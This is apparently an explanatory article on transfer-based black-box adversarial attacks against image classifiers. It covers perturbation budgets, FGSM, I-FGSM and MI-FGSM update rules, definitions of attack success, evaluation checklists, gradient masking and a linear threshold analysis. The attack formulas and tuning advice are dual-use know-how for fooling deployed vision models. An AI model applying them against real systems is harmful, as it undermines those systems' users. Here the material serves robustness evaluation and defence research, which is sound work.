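# Transfer-based black-box attacks on image classifiers: how attack success depends on perturbation size

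## Surrogate, target and perturbation budget

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. An adversarial image is a picture altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong, although a person still sees the original object. An attacker can make one most easily by looking inside the classifier. In a transfer-based attack, the attacker lacks that access and instead crafts the image on their own model, the surrogate. They then submit it to the target, the model they want to fool, hoping that the two models share a weakness. How often this works depends heavily on how much the attacker may change each pixel.

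### What the attacker holds

The attacker first downloads a published classifier or trains one to serve as the surrogate. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) uses VGG16, an older convolutional network that was pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection and then trained for ten rounds on the smaller CIFAR-10 collection. It labelled 89% of the test images correctly. Because the surrogate is on the attacker's own machine, the attacker can compute how each pixel affects its error and change the pixels to increase that error. The attacker then sends the altered image to the target.

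Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, define a strict setting in which the attacker has full access to one or more surrogates, has no access to the target's parameters or gradients, and sends the target no queries while crafting the attack. The threat model in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) also rules out any knowledge of the target's training data, whereas Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, assume that the attacker has that data and trains the surrogate on it. The two assumptions differ less in practice, because the surrogates and targets in tests such as those by Awad and colleagues are all ImageNet classifiers and so share training data whatever the threat model allows. An attacker would probably do worse against an unknown commercial model.

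A white-box attack uses the gradients of the model it is tested on. Every transfer-based attack includes a white-box attack on the surrogate. In a query attack, the attacker repeatedly sends trial images to the target and uses its answers to adjust them. Score-based query attacks use the target's output probabilities, while decision-based ones use only its top label. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) describes both as working within a limited number of queries. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, note that query attacks generally succeed more often than transfer attacks. They also describe hybrids such as BASES, which crafts images on several surrogates and uses the target's answers to reweight the surrogates. Such hybrids are not strictly transfer-based, because they query the target while crafting the images.

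A transfer attacker does not query the target and has no guarantee that the target will misclassify the adversarial example. According to *Contract And Conquer* (2026), other black-box methods share this weakness.

### The discovery of transfer

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples and found that they transfer. In one experiment, they split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained small networks on each. They then altered test images just enough that a network trained on the first half misclassified all of them. A network of the same design trained on the second half misclassified 5.9% of the altered images, compared with 2.4% for images with random noise of about the same strength, so the transfer was weak.

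Enlarging the same alterations from an average distortion of about 0.06 to 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, raised the second network's error to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that strength. These were tiny networks without convolutional layers, so the percentages should not be applied to modern photo classifiers. Still, the first measurement anyone made already showed that attack success depends on perturbation size.

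In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow trained five neural networks, each on a separate set of 10,000 MNIST digits. At least 49% of the adversarial images crafted on any one network fooled each of the others. Transfer between different kinds of model was less consistent. Neural networks misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27% of the images crafted on other kinds of model, while decision trees misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29%.

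The same group also attacked a real service, a classifier hosted by the online deep-learning company MetaMind. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) had no large training set, so they sent synthetic images to the classifier and trained a surrogate on the labels it returned. MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the images they then crafted on that surrogate. They queried the classifier to train the surrogate but not to craft the images, so the attack is a borderline case under the modern definition of a transfer-based attack. Most later studies build the surrogate without querying the target.

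### The perturbation budget

Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion as a root mean square over the whole image. Most of the later literature on transfer uses a cap on each pixel instead. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the rule is

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

where the left side, the ℓ∞ norm, is the largest change to any single value in the image. A colour picture has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), each normally a whole number from 0 to 255. The perturbation budget ε is the most that any of them may move, up or down. At ε = 8 the attacker may move all of them by 8.

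| ε (out of 255) | Share of the pixel range | As a decimal | Where a value of 120 may end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6% | 0.016 | 116 to 124 |
| 8 | 3.1% | 0.031 | 112 to 128 |
| 16 | 6.3% | 0.063 | 104 to 136 |
| 32 | 12.5% | 0.125 | 88 to 152 |

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why a change of 3% could matter. Such a model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels has 150,528 values, so many small changes add up to a large shift. In a linear model, the shift is also proportional to ε. Real networks are only partly linear, so how closely they follow this proportionality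 has to be measured.

Papers express the same budget in different units, as 16, 16/255 or 0.063. Awad and colleagues use whole numbers, with 8 meaning 8/255. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark of more than a hundred transfer-based attacks, uses 16/255. According to *CAAD 2018* (2018), the rules of an attack contest at the NIPS 2017 conference set an "unnormalized integer" difference between 4 and 16.

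Values of ε written as decimals are easy to misread because they depend on how the software rescales pixel values. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = .25 on MNIST with pixels running from 0 to 1, which is about 64 out of 255. Their famous picture of a fooled ImageNet classifier has ε = .007, which corresponds to 1 out of 255, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. On the 0-to-1 scale it would be nearly 2 out of 255, but that classifier converted pixels to a different range.

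### Three ways to spend the budget

The main attacks here use the loss J(x, y), which grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label y for image x. The gradient ∇J indicates, for each value in the image, whether raising that value slightly would raise or lower the loss. In a transfer-based attack, the attacker computes both J and ∇J on the surrogate.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step of full size:

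x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, broke this into many small steps of size α and recomputed the gradient after each. They called it the basic iterative method, or BIM; most transfer papers call it I-FGSM:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip{xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y))}, starting from x₀ = x

Clip replaces any pixel value that is more than ε from the original, or outside the range 0 to 255, with the nearest value that meets both limits.

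MI-FGSM adds momentum. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, keep a running total g of past gradients and step in the direction of the total:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J(xₜ, y) / ‖∇J(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Clip{xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)}, starting from g₀ = 0

The division puts the gradients of different steps on a common scale, since their sizes vary a lot. The decay factor μ sets how much the past gradients contribute to each step. With μ = 0, the method is the same as I-FGSM. Attacks transferred best in the paper's tests at μ = 1, which gives every past gradient full weight.

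Suppose a value starts at 100, with ε = 8 and α = 5, so that it must stay between 92 and 108. At the first step the gradient is positive and the value moves to 105, which is allowed. At the second step the gradient is positive again, the value moves to 110, and Clip returns it to 108. (A bright value of 252 would meet the other limit first: one step takes it to 257, and Clip returns it to 255.)

Suppose instead that the second gradient is negative and a third the size of the first. I-FGSM uses only the current sign, so it moves the value from 105 back to 100, where it started. MI-FGSM with μ = 1 adds the two gradients, say 3 and −1, and gets a positive total, so it moves the value up to 110, which Clip cuts to 108.

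Two attacks with the same ε can change an image by different total amounts. FGSM changes nearly every value by the full ε, while I-FGSM may leave many values close to where they began. Dong and colleagues suggest that the larger total change under momentum, along with a steadier direction, may help explain why MI-FGSM transfers better. At ε = 16, with one version of Google's Inception network as surrogate and the next version as target, I-FGSM fooled the target on 22.8% of images, one-step FGSM on 28.2% and MI-FGSM on 48.8%. These rates count only images that all the models in the study had classified correctly beforehand. The figures are from 2017 and the networks are old, but Wang and colleagues still use MI-FGSM as the default base for building and comparing newer attacks.

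Real attacks use smaller steps than the worked example. Kurakin and colleagues move each value by 1 per step, with 5 steps at ε = 4 and 20 at ε = 16; Wang and colleagues take ten steps of 1.6 at ε = 16. When the step is exactly ε divided by the number of steps, the image cannot leave the budget, and the attack only has to keep values between 0 and 255. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a close relative of I-FGSM used in many studies, starts from a random point inside the budget and does need clipping to stay within it, as *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) explains.

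Most newer attacks build on this core method. Input-transformation attacks compute the gradient on altered copies of the image, such as randomly resized and padded ones, so that the perturbation depends less on any one version of the image. Ensemble attacks craft a single image against several surrogates at once, since an image that fools several models should be more likely to fool another.

### Untargeted and targeted goals

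All the formulas above describe an untargeted attack, in which any wrong label counts. A targeted attack seeks one chosen wrong label y\*, and the attacker steps so as to lower the loss for that label:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip{xₜ − α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y\*))}

ImageNet has many near-identical classes, so an untargeted attack may only swap one breed of sled dog for another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore targeted the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability. Dong and colleagues, in the 2019 benchmark, chose a wrong label at random as the target. Targeted attacks need more computation, and Wang and colleagues allowed them 300 steps, compared with 10 for untargeted attacks. A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether the attack was targeted or untargeted.

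### Adversarial training

The main defence is to train the classifier on adversarial images. Goodfellow and colleagues did this by giving equal weight to the loss on clean images and on FGSM images. On MNIST at ε = 64, the share of adversarial images that fooled their network fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. In transfer tests, images crafted on the original network fooled the adversarially trained network 19.6% of the time, and images crafted on the adversarially trained network fooled the original 40.9% of the time.

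Modern versions pose the task as a contest between two optimisers. For each training image, an inner loop searches for the perturbation δ within the budget that does the most damage, and an outer loop adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce that damage:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(x + δ, y) ]

In practice, a few steps of PGD approximate the inner maximum. Many transfer studies target models trained with ensemble adversarial training, a variant that adds images crafted on other models to the training data. These images are closer to what a transfer attacker will send.

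The ε in this formula is a training budget, which may differ from the ε of the attack. The defended models that Dong and colleagues collected in 2019 included CIFAR-10 networks trained for ε = 8 and ImageNet networks trained for ε = 16. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, uses ε = 4 for ImageNet, as Djilani and colleagues report. An attack at ε = 16 on a model trained for ε = 4 allows perturbations four times as large as those the model was trained to resist.

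### The test images

Nearly all the evidence comes from two image datasets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and a validation set of 50,000 images. Running every attack on all 50,000 takes a lot of computation, so researchers use smaller sets. Wang and colleagues use a standard set of 1,000 ImageNet-like pictures, and Awad and colleagues draw 2,000 images from the validation set, two per class. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels.

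The perturbation budget, ε, differs between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* calls ε = 4 "conservative" and ε = 8 "aggressive" for CIFAR-10, while ε = 16 has long been the usual choice in transfer studies on ImageNet. Some test samples contain only images that the models already classify correctly, while others also include misclassified images. This changes the denominator of the attack success rate, which is the share of images on which the attack causes an error.

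## Attack success rate and the strength of the attacker

Researchers who report an attack success rate differ in how they count errors and which images they divide by. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, that many authors require the classifier to have labelled the original image correctly, while some accept any change of label. One experiment can therefore give several rates. A low rate is also ambiguous because it can result from either a weak attack or a robust target.

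### Four definitions of success

In their 2019 benchmark, Dong and colleagues consider only images that the target labelled correctly before the attack, and define the attack success rate as the share of those it gets wrong afterwards.

Wang and colleagues calculate the success rate as the share of all adversarial images that the target labels incorrectly. An image that the target already got wrong before the attack therefore usually counts as a success. Their glossary describes the clean images as ones that networks can classify correctly, but their formula does not exclude those that a particular target got wrong.

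Djilani and colleagues count an attack as successful if the target model labels the altered image differently from the original. They chose this measure because robust accuracy depends partly on how accurate the model was before the attack. For a model that labels every clean image correctly, their success rate equals 100% minus the robust accuracy.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) altered 1,000 random ImageNet images and kept those that the surrogate labelled correctly when clean and wrongly when altered. Their "transfer rate" is the share of the kept images that the target also mislabelled when altered. It measures the success of an attacker who tries each image on the surrogate and sends the target only those that fooled the surrogate.

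Suppose a target model classifies 800 of 1,000 clean images correctly. The attack makes it misclassify 200 of those 800. The attack also changes the target's label on 50 of the 200 images that the target already misclassified, each time to another wrong label. The attack fools the surrogate on 600 of the 800 images, including 180 of the 200 that it makes the target misclassify.

| Definition | Counted as successes | Divided by | Rate |
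|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | right before, wrong after: 200 | images the target had right: 800 | 25% |
| Wang and colleagues | wrong after, whatever came before: 400 | all images: 1,000 | 40% |
| Djilani and colleagues | label changed: 250 | all images: 1,000 | 25% |
| Kurakin and colleagues | wrong after, among images that fooled the surrogate: 180 | images that fooled the surrogate: 600 | 30% |

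The two rates are both 25% by coincidence. If the attack had changed the label on 100 of the images the target already misclassified, instead of 50, the rate based on changed labels would have been 30%, while the rate based on images the target had classified correctly would have stayed at 25%. Counting every changed label as a success also includes changes from a wrong label to the right one, which help the target.

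The 40% includes the target's ordinary mistakes. If a is the target's accuracy on clean images and D is the success rate among images it had right, and if the images it had wrong stay wrong, then the share of all errors is

W = (1 − a) + a · D

In this example, W is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, and it would be 0.2 without any attack. Including these existing errors matters most for defended models, which often have lower clean accuracy. Dong and colleagues measured clean accuracies of 78.0% for an undefended Inception v3 and 49.0% for a network defended by adversarial logit pairing, a variant of adversarial training. If an attack caused each network to misclassify a quarter of the images it had classified correctly, the attack's success rate counting all errors would be about 42% on the undefended network and 63% on the defended one. A reader might conclude that the defence had made the network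 more vulnerable, although the attack did the same relative damage to both.

The 30% in the table depends on a simplification. Kurakin and colleagues require the surrogate, but not the target, to have classified the clean image correctly. Suppose the attack also fooled the surrogate on 100 of the 200 clean images that the target already misclassified. Those images would count in both the numerator and the denominator, raising the rate to 280 out of 700, or 40%.

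The filter can change a comparison between attacks considerably. Kurakin and colleagues crafted images at ε = 16 on one Inception v3 network and tested them on another that differed only in its random starting weights and the order of its training images. For an iterative attack aimed at the least likely class, the transfer rate was 13%, while the target's error rate on all 1,000 images was 32%. For FGSM, the two figures were 56% and 52%. Filtering lowers the rate by removing images that the surrogate misclassified before the attack, since the target probably misclassifies many of them too. It also raises the rate by removing images on which the attack failed. The iterative attack hardly ever failed on the surrogate, so in its case filtering mostly removed images that the surrogate had already misclassified.

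The denominator of the transfer rate also grows with the budget, because a larger ε fools the surrogate on more images. In the same experiments, it grew by less than 1% between ε = 8 and ε = 16, too little to distort the comparison. It could change much more with a weak attack at small budgets.

The reported success rate also depends on how a success is defined and which images are counted. ImageNet researchers sometimes count an error only when the correct label is not among the model's five most likely answers. Under this stricter rule, the transfer rate of I-FGSM between the two Inception networks was 15% instead of 46%. For targeted attacks, Dong and colleagues count only images that receive the attacker's chosen label and divide by all the images, including those the target model already misclassified. The model's ordinary mistakes add little to this rate because they seldom match the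 chosen label.

### Why low success does not prove robustness

In the worked case the target still labels 600 of the 1,000 images correctly, so its measured robust accuracy is 60%, which is an upper bound on the true figure. Djilani and colleagues strictly define robust accuracy as the share of images that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing it exactly is generally intractable, even for very small networks. An attack tries only some of the permitted perturbations, and a transfer-based attack commonly submits one altered copy of each image. A weaker attack may overestimate robust accuracy by a wider margin.

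Running more than one attack can lower the bound. Carlini and colleagues recommend combining attacks image by image, counting an image as misclassified if any attack succeeds on it. Suppose a second attack also succeeds on 200 of the 800 images, including 120 on which the first succeeded. Each attack alone reduces the target's accuracy to 60%, but together they succeed on 280 images and reduce it to 52%.

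Transfer attacks can make a model look far more robust than it is. Wang and colleagues tested several models at ε = 16, including ViT, a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. ViT mislabelled only 7.5% of the images they crafted with I-FGSM on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. When they used ViT itself as the surrogate for an attack designed for transformers, it mislabelled all 1,000 images. Both tests used the same budget, so robustness at that budget cannot explain the 7.5% rate.

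Treating a target's resistance as evidence of robustness requires knowing that the attack worked on the surrogate, used its full perturbation budget, and would not have found more errors with more steps. An attack can meet all these conditions and still fail on the target because its perturbation exploits something peculiar to the surrogate.

### Checking the attack

Carlini and colleagues wrote their checklist for white-box tests of defences. In a transfer study, most of the checks apply to the surrogate, where the attacker optimises the perturbation.

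An iterative attack on an undefended surrogate at ε = 16 should succeed on nearly every image. If it doesn't, the attack probably has a mistake, such as pixel values on the wrong scale or a step in the wrong direction. In a targeted attack, for example, using a plus sign where the formula needs a minus moves the image away from the chosen label. Even a correct attack may fail on an adversarially trained surrogate when ε is small, so the researcher has to raise ε and check whether the success rate approaches 100%. Carlini and colleagues also recommend attacking a similar model without the defence. If the images fail on that model too, the defence is not the reason they fail.

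Ten steps of size 1 can change a pixel value by at most 10, even if the perturbation budget ε is larger. Results labelled ε = 16 and ε = 32 would then both be results for a budget of 10, and success would seem to level off as ε grew. Kurakin and colleagues avoided this with a rule that increases the number of steps with ε, giving 10 steps of size 1 at ε = 8, 20 at ε = 16 and 36 at ε = 32. In most experiments, Dong and colleagues instead set the step size to 0.15ε, so ten steps can cover 1.5ε.

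The researcher can check this directly by recording the largest change in each image. The researcher should do this after saving the image, because attacks often produce fractional pixel values and ordinary image files store whole numbers. Wang and colleagues found several studies that tested unsaved images with fractional values, and they recommend saving images before testing them. JPEG compression can also alter the perturbation, which matters more when ε is only 4.

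An attack has converged when more steps no longer raise its success rate. To check this, researchers plot the success rate against the number of steps and see where it levels off. As a quicker check, Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and seeing whether the success rate rises. If an attack fools the surrogate on 70% of images with 10 steps and 85% with 20, the 10-step figure understates what the attack can do.

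An attack needs more steps when the perturbation budget is larger or the step size is smaller. At ε = 8 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues expect white-box attacks with a step size of 1 to converge in under 100 or 1,000 iterations, though they cite cases that needed a million. Transfer studies commonly use ten steps, which is enough on an undefended ResNet-50, where Wang and colleagues got a 99.6% success rate with I-FGSM, but may be far too few on a defended surrogate. Saving computation is not a good reason to stop early, since few real attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, and extra steps on the surrogate require no queries to the target.

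Dong and colleagues also plot this curve for defended targets. It distinguishes a defence that fails after 10 attack steps from one that fails after 100, even if both end at zero accuracy. They found that the ranking of two defences can change with the number of steps or with ε, so a comparison at one setting does not establish which is more robust.

A larger perturbation budget ε permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the best possible attack cannot do worse as ε grows. A falling success rate therefore indicates a flaw in the attack. White-box tests by Kurakin and colleagues on an undefended Inception v3 include an example of such a fall. The table gives the network's accuracy on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Any wrong label counts as an error, even for attacks that target the least-likely class.

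| Attack | No attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, least likely class | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Iterative, away from the true class (I-FGSM) | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

Under the one-step attack, accuracy rose from 27.2% to 29.5% when the budget doubled from 8 to 16, even though the network was no more robust. A single step follows the gradient at the original image, which approximates the loss less accurately as the step gets longer. This attack alone would suggest a robust accuracy near 30% at ε = 16, but the iterative least-likely-class attack reduced it to below 1%. FGSM also gained very little from a larger budget. Its error rate stayed between about 63% and 69% from ε = 2 to ε = 32.

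The attack's goal also mattered. The untargeted I-FGSM used the same step size and number of steps as the iterative least-likely attack but left 25.9% of images correctly labelled at ε = 16. Carlini and colleagues warn that aiming at a particular class sometimes works better in practice, although an untargeted attack should in principle be easier. These results are from 2016 and the exact percentages apply to old networks, but Wang and colleagues still found a wide gap between one-step and iterative attacks on the surrogate in 2026.

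An attack on the surrogate should reach 100% success when the perturbation has no size limit, because the attacker can replace the picture with one of another class. Even at ε = 128, the attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey, and the classifier can then only guess. If success stalls at 90% without a limit, something is blocking the search, and the results at small budgets are suspect too. This check tests only the attack. It doesn't show whether an error at such a budget means anything about the classifier, or how the attack compares with random noise of the same size.

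A white-box attacker can do anything a transfer attacker can, including submitting images crafted on another model, so a good white-box attack on the target should succeed at least as often as a transfer-based one. A researcher with full access to the target can check this, though a real transfer attacker can't. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing the attacks on each image as well as on average, and looking for images on which only the transfer attack succeeds. If there are more than a few, usually the white-box attack is faulty or the target's gradients are misleading.

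Passing every check does not prove that an attack is strong. Carlini and colleagues call their list "neither necessary nor sufficient", since an ineffective defence could probably pass it and some of the strongest defences known in 2019 did not satisfy every item. They also consider standard attacks with default settings inadequate, because researchers developed those attacks against earlier defences. The attack has to take account of how the new defence works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-tests published defences in this way, looking for weaknesses that each original evaluation might have missed and building an attack around them. It concludes that a claim of robustness needs a strong test of this kind, not that the underlying techniques are worthless.

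### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the model's gradients useless to an attacker but leaves the model vulnerable to small perturbations. The usual attacks then fail because they cannot find these perturbations.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classifying the image. Values of 100 and 101 both round to 96, so raising a pixel from 100 to 101 does not change the classifier's output, and the gradient for that pixel is zero. The same is true of nearly every other pixel. I-FGSM moves each pixel by the sign of its gradient, so it leaves these pixels unchanged whether ε is 4 or 32. Yet raising the value from 100 to 113 would make it round to 128 instead of 96, so changing the pixel by 13 would change the value the classifier receives by 32.

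In the checks, one sign of the problem is that white-box success stays near zero as the steps or the budget increase, and it may remain there even with no bound on the perturbation. A transfer-based attack can still succeed, because the attacker computes the gradients on a surrogate that does no rounding. The target then seems to resist white-box attacks better than transfer attacks, which cannot be true of the best attacks of each kind. A query attack that uses no gradients can reveal the same contradiction.

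A researcher who recognises the masking can often get round it. For a preprocessing step that changes the image only slightly, Carlini and colleagues suggest running the step normally when classifying the image but treating it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. In the example, the attacker would round the pixels to get the prediction but ignore the rounding when deciding which way to change them. Awad and colleagues note that early defences often relied on hiding gradients, and that attacks adapted to those defences showed the security was false.

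Adversarial training can mask gradients too. Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 on images from the one-step least-likely attack. At ε = 16, it labelled 73.9% of images correctly under that attack, close to its 77.6% accuracy on clean images. Under the iterative version, accuracy fell to 1.5%, close to the undefended network's 0.7%. Carlini and colleagues explain that weak adversarial training can leave the gradient near an image pointing in a direction that doesn't help the attacker, so a one-step attack fails. They therefore advise against relying on the training attack when evaluating the defence.

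Kurakin and colleagues both trained and tested a network with FGSM, and found that it classified 76.6% of clean images correctly but 87.0% of adversarial images at ε = 16. They call this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its step, and the resulting pattern is simple enough that the network could learn to infer the label from it. Accuracy that is higher under attack than on clean images shows that the attack is not working.

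Masking in the target model weakens white-box attacks but does not interfere with crafting transfer-based ones. Masking in the surrogate undermines a transfer-based attack because the attacker follows misleading gradients. The attacker may then wrongly attribute the failure to the target, so the success rate on the surrogate is the first thing to check. The perturbation budget used in adversarial training also matters. Djilani and colleagues describe earlier work in which training with small perturbations led to masking, which a black-box attack overcame by doubling its own budget, while training with larger perturbations improved robustness.

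### When the surrogate falls but the target does not

A high success rate on the surrogate is a poor guide to how well the images will transfer. Wang and colleagues crafted images on ResNet-50 at ε = 16 with many attacks and tested the same images on a range of targets. Their success rates count all errors on the 1,000 adversarial images. Four of the attacks show the pattern. The MEF attack looks for perturbations that keep working when the image changes slightly.

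| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% |

Going from FGSM's single step to I-FGSM's ten steps doubled success on the surrogate but lowered it on both targets. I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and MEF have almost the same success rate on the surrogate, ResNet-50, but their rates on ViT range from 7.5% to 68.4%. Testing ViT only with I-FGSM would therefore miss most of the errors that a better transfer attack could cause, even though I-FGSM works almost perfectly on the surrogate. Beyond a certain point, surrogate success stops being a useful guide to success on other models. DeCoWA, which warps the image while computing gradients, reached 92.6% on ResNet-50 but 98.7% on VGG-16.

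FGSM was also more successful on VGG-16 than on the surrogate. This is consistent with the rule that white-box attacks should do at least as well as transfer attacks, because the rule compares attacks on the same target. Here, that means comparing the transfer attack with a strong white-box attack on VGG-16. When Wang and colleagues included VGG-16 among four surrogates in a standard ensemble attack, VGG-16 mislabelled every image.

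The check that an iterative attack should beat a one-step attack applies to the surrogate, where more steps should cause more errors. On a separate target, the one-step attack can do better even when the code is correct, as it did here and in the 2016 tests between Inception networks. Convergence also refers to the surrogate, so a flat curve means that the attacker has little left to gain on that model. A different attack may still transfer much better.

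Researchers need several different transfer attacks to judge a target's resistance, and some evidence that the images fool other targets. Carlini and colleagues recommend a surrogate that is as similar as possible to the target and trained on the same data, or an ensemble of surrogates where possible. They also recommend using images that the surrogate mislabels with high confidence. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, using four convolutional surrogates together instead of ResNet-50 alone raised success on ViT from 14.5% to 32.2%. Success on ResNet-50 barely changed, from 99.9% to 99.4%.

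The definition of success also affects how to read their results for an adversarially trained target. FGSM scored 40.0% on it, I-FGSM 39.7% and MI-FGSM 40.6%, and the lowest score among all the untargeted attacks was 38.4%. Attacks that differ enormously on ViT differ by less than a point here, most likely because the model mislabels nearly 40% of the images before anyone alters them. That would also explain why I-FGSM scored higher on this defended model than on undefended VGG-16.

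The targeted attacks support this reading, since ordinary mistakes contribute almost nothing to their scores. All but one of them scored between 0.0% and 0.3% on the same model. The exception, OPS, scored 45.2%. It crafts images using many random transformations and perturbations. Its targeted success was also higher on all five defended targets than on any undefended target except the surrogate. This is the opposite of what one would expect, so the result needs an independent check.

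If the clean error were 38%, then by the formula given earlier, I-FGSM would succeed on only about 3% of the images the target model originally classified correctly. MEF's rate would fall from 47.6% to about 15%, and OPS's untargeted rate from 60.9% to about 37%. The 38% is an assumption based on the pattern of scores. Running the target model on the 1,000 unaltered images would measure the clean error.

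## Why adversarial examples may fail on the target

A perturbation that moves an image across the surrogate's decision boundary may not move it far enough to cross the target's boundary, or may move it away from that boundary. Whether the perturbation fools the target depends on how far the image is from the target's boundary, how sensitive the target is to small changes, and how well the perturbation's direction works against the target. These three factors can be combined to calculate the threshold budget, the smallest ε at which a given attack fools the target on a given image.

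### The threshold budget

For an image that the target labels correctly, the margin m is the target's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. The target makes an error once m drops below zero. For each value i in the image, gᵢ is the amount by which m falls when that value rises by 1 out of 255. When only two labels compete, the vector g points in the same direction as the gradient of the target's loss.

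The attacker cannot see g. In a one-step attack, they move each value by ε in the direction sᵢ, which is +1 or −1 according to the sign of the surrogate's gradient. If the target behaves like a linear function near the image, the new margin is

m − ε · (g₁s₁ + g₂s₂ + … + gₙsₙ)

The sum in brackets is largest when every sᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ. It then equals ‖g‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of g. Dividing the actual sum by this maximum gives a measure of gradient alignment:

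a = (g₁s₁ + g₂s₂ + … + gₙsₙ) / ‖g‖₁

The margin therefore falls by ε · a · ‖g‖₁, and for positive a it reaches zero at

ε\* = m / (a · ‖g‖₁)

The alignment a runs from −1, when every sign disagrees, to 1, when every sign agrees. Values count for more when the target is more sensitive to them. Suppose an image had only three values, with g = (5, 3, 2). If the surrogate gets only the second sign wrong, a is (5 − 3 + 2)/10 = 0.4. If it gets only the first sign wrong, a is (−5 + 3 + 2)/10 = 0, even though the other two signs are right.

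A white-box attacker has a = 1 and a threshold of m/‖g‖₁. The transfer threshold is the white-box threshold divided by a. For an image with a white-box threshold of 1, the table shows how much of the original margin remains after a transfer-based attack. A negative figure means the attack fooled the target.

| Alignment a | Threshold budget | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
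| 0.1 | 10 | 60% | 20% | −60% | −220% |
| 0.02 | 50 | 92% | 84% | 68% | 36% |
| 0 | none | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| −0.02 | none | 108% | 116% | 132% | 164% |

With a = 0.1, the attack fails at budgets of 4 and 8 and succeeds at 16 and 32. With a = 0.02, it fails at all four. When a is zero or negative, the attack fails at any budget, and when a is negative, a larger budget strengthens the target's correct prediction. An a of 0.1 requires the signs to agree on only 55% of the gradient's weight, and an a of 0.02 requires only 51%.

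If the weight is spread evenly over the input values, random signs typically give an alignment a of about ±0.0026 on a typical ImageNet input, which has 150,528 values, and about ±0.018 on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072. An alignment of 0.02 is therefore nearly eight times the chance level on ImageNet but close to chance on CIFAR-10.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) give the general form of this argument in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*. They approximate the target's loss as linear, then insert the perturbation that works best on the surrogate. When the limit is on the perturbation's overall length (its ℓ2 norm), the ratio of the transfer attack's effect to the white-box attack's effect is the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients. The quantity a is the counterpart when the limit is on the change to each pixel.

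The formula also contains the size of the target's gradient. Demontis and colleagues found that stronger regularisation, which penalises complicated solutions during training, gave models smaller gradients and made them harder to attack. This held only among models of the same kind. In their tests, a weakly regularised logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable. This is partly because doubling all of a model's scores doubles both the margin m and the gradient size ‖g‖₁, which leaves the threshold unchanged.

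### Where the straight line fails

The linear approximation is most reliable for small perturbations. For larger ones, it is reliable only if the target's gradient changes little from one input to another, as Demontis and colleagues note. Otherwise, the approximation misses a change in the margin that grows with ε².

Suppose that m and ‖g‖₁ are both 1, that a = 0, and that curvature lowers the margin by 0.005 · ε². The margin is then 0.68 at ε = 8 and −0.28 at ε = 16, so the attack succeeds at ε = 16, although it would fail under the linear formula. If the curvature has the opposite sign, a longer step can restore part of the margin. This would explain why the one-step attack tested by Kurakin and colleagues did worse at ε = 16 than at ε = 8.

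Other factors can shift the result in either direction. As the perturbation grows, a different wrong label may become the closest competitor, which changes g abruptly. Some pixel values reach 0 or 255 and cannot change by the full amount. An iterative attack follows a new surrogate gradient at each step, so its alignment can change with the perturbation budget.

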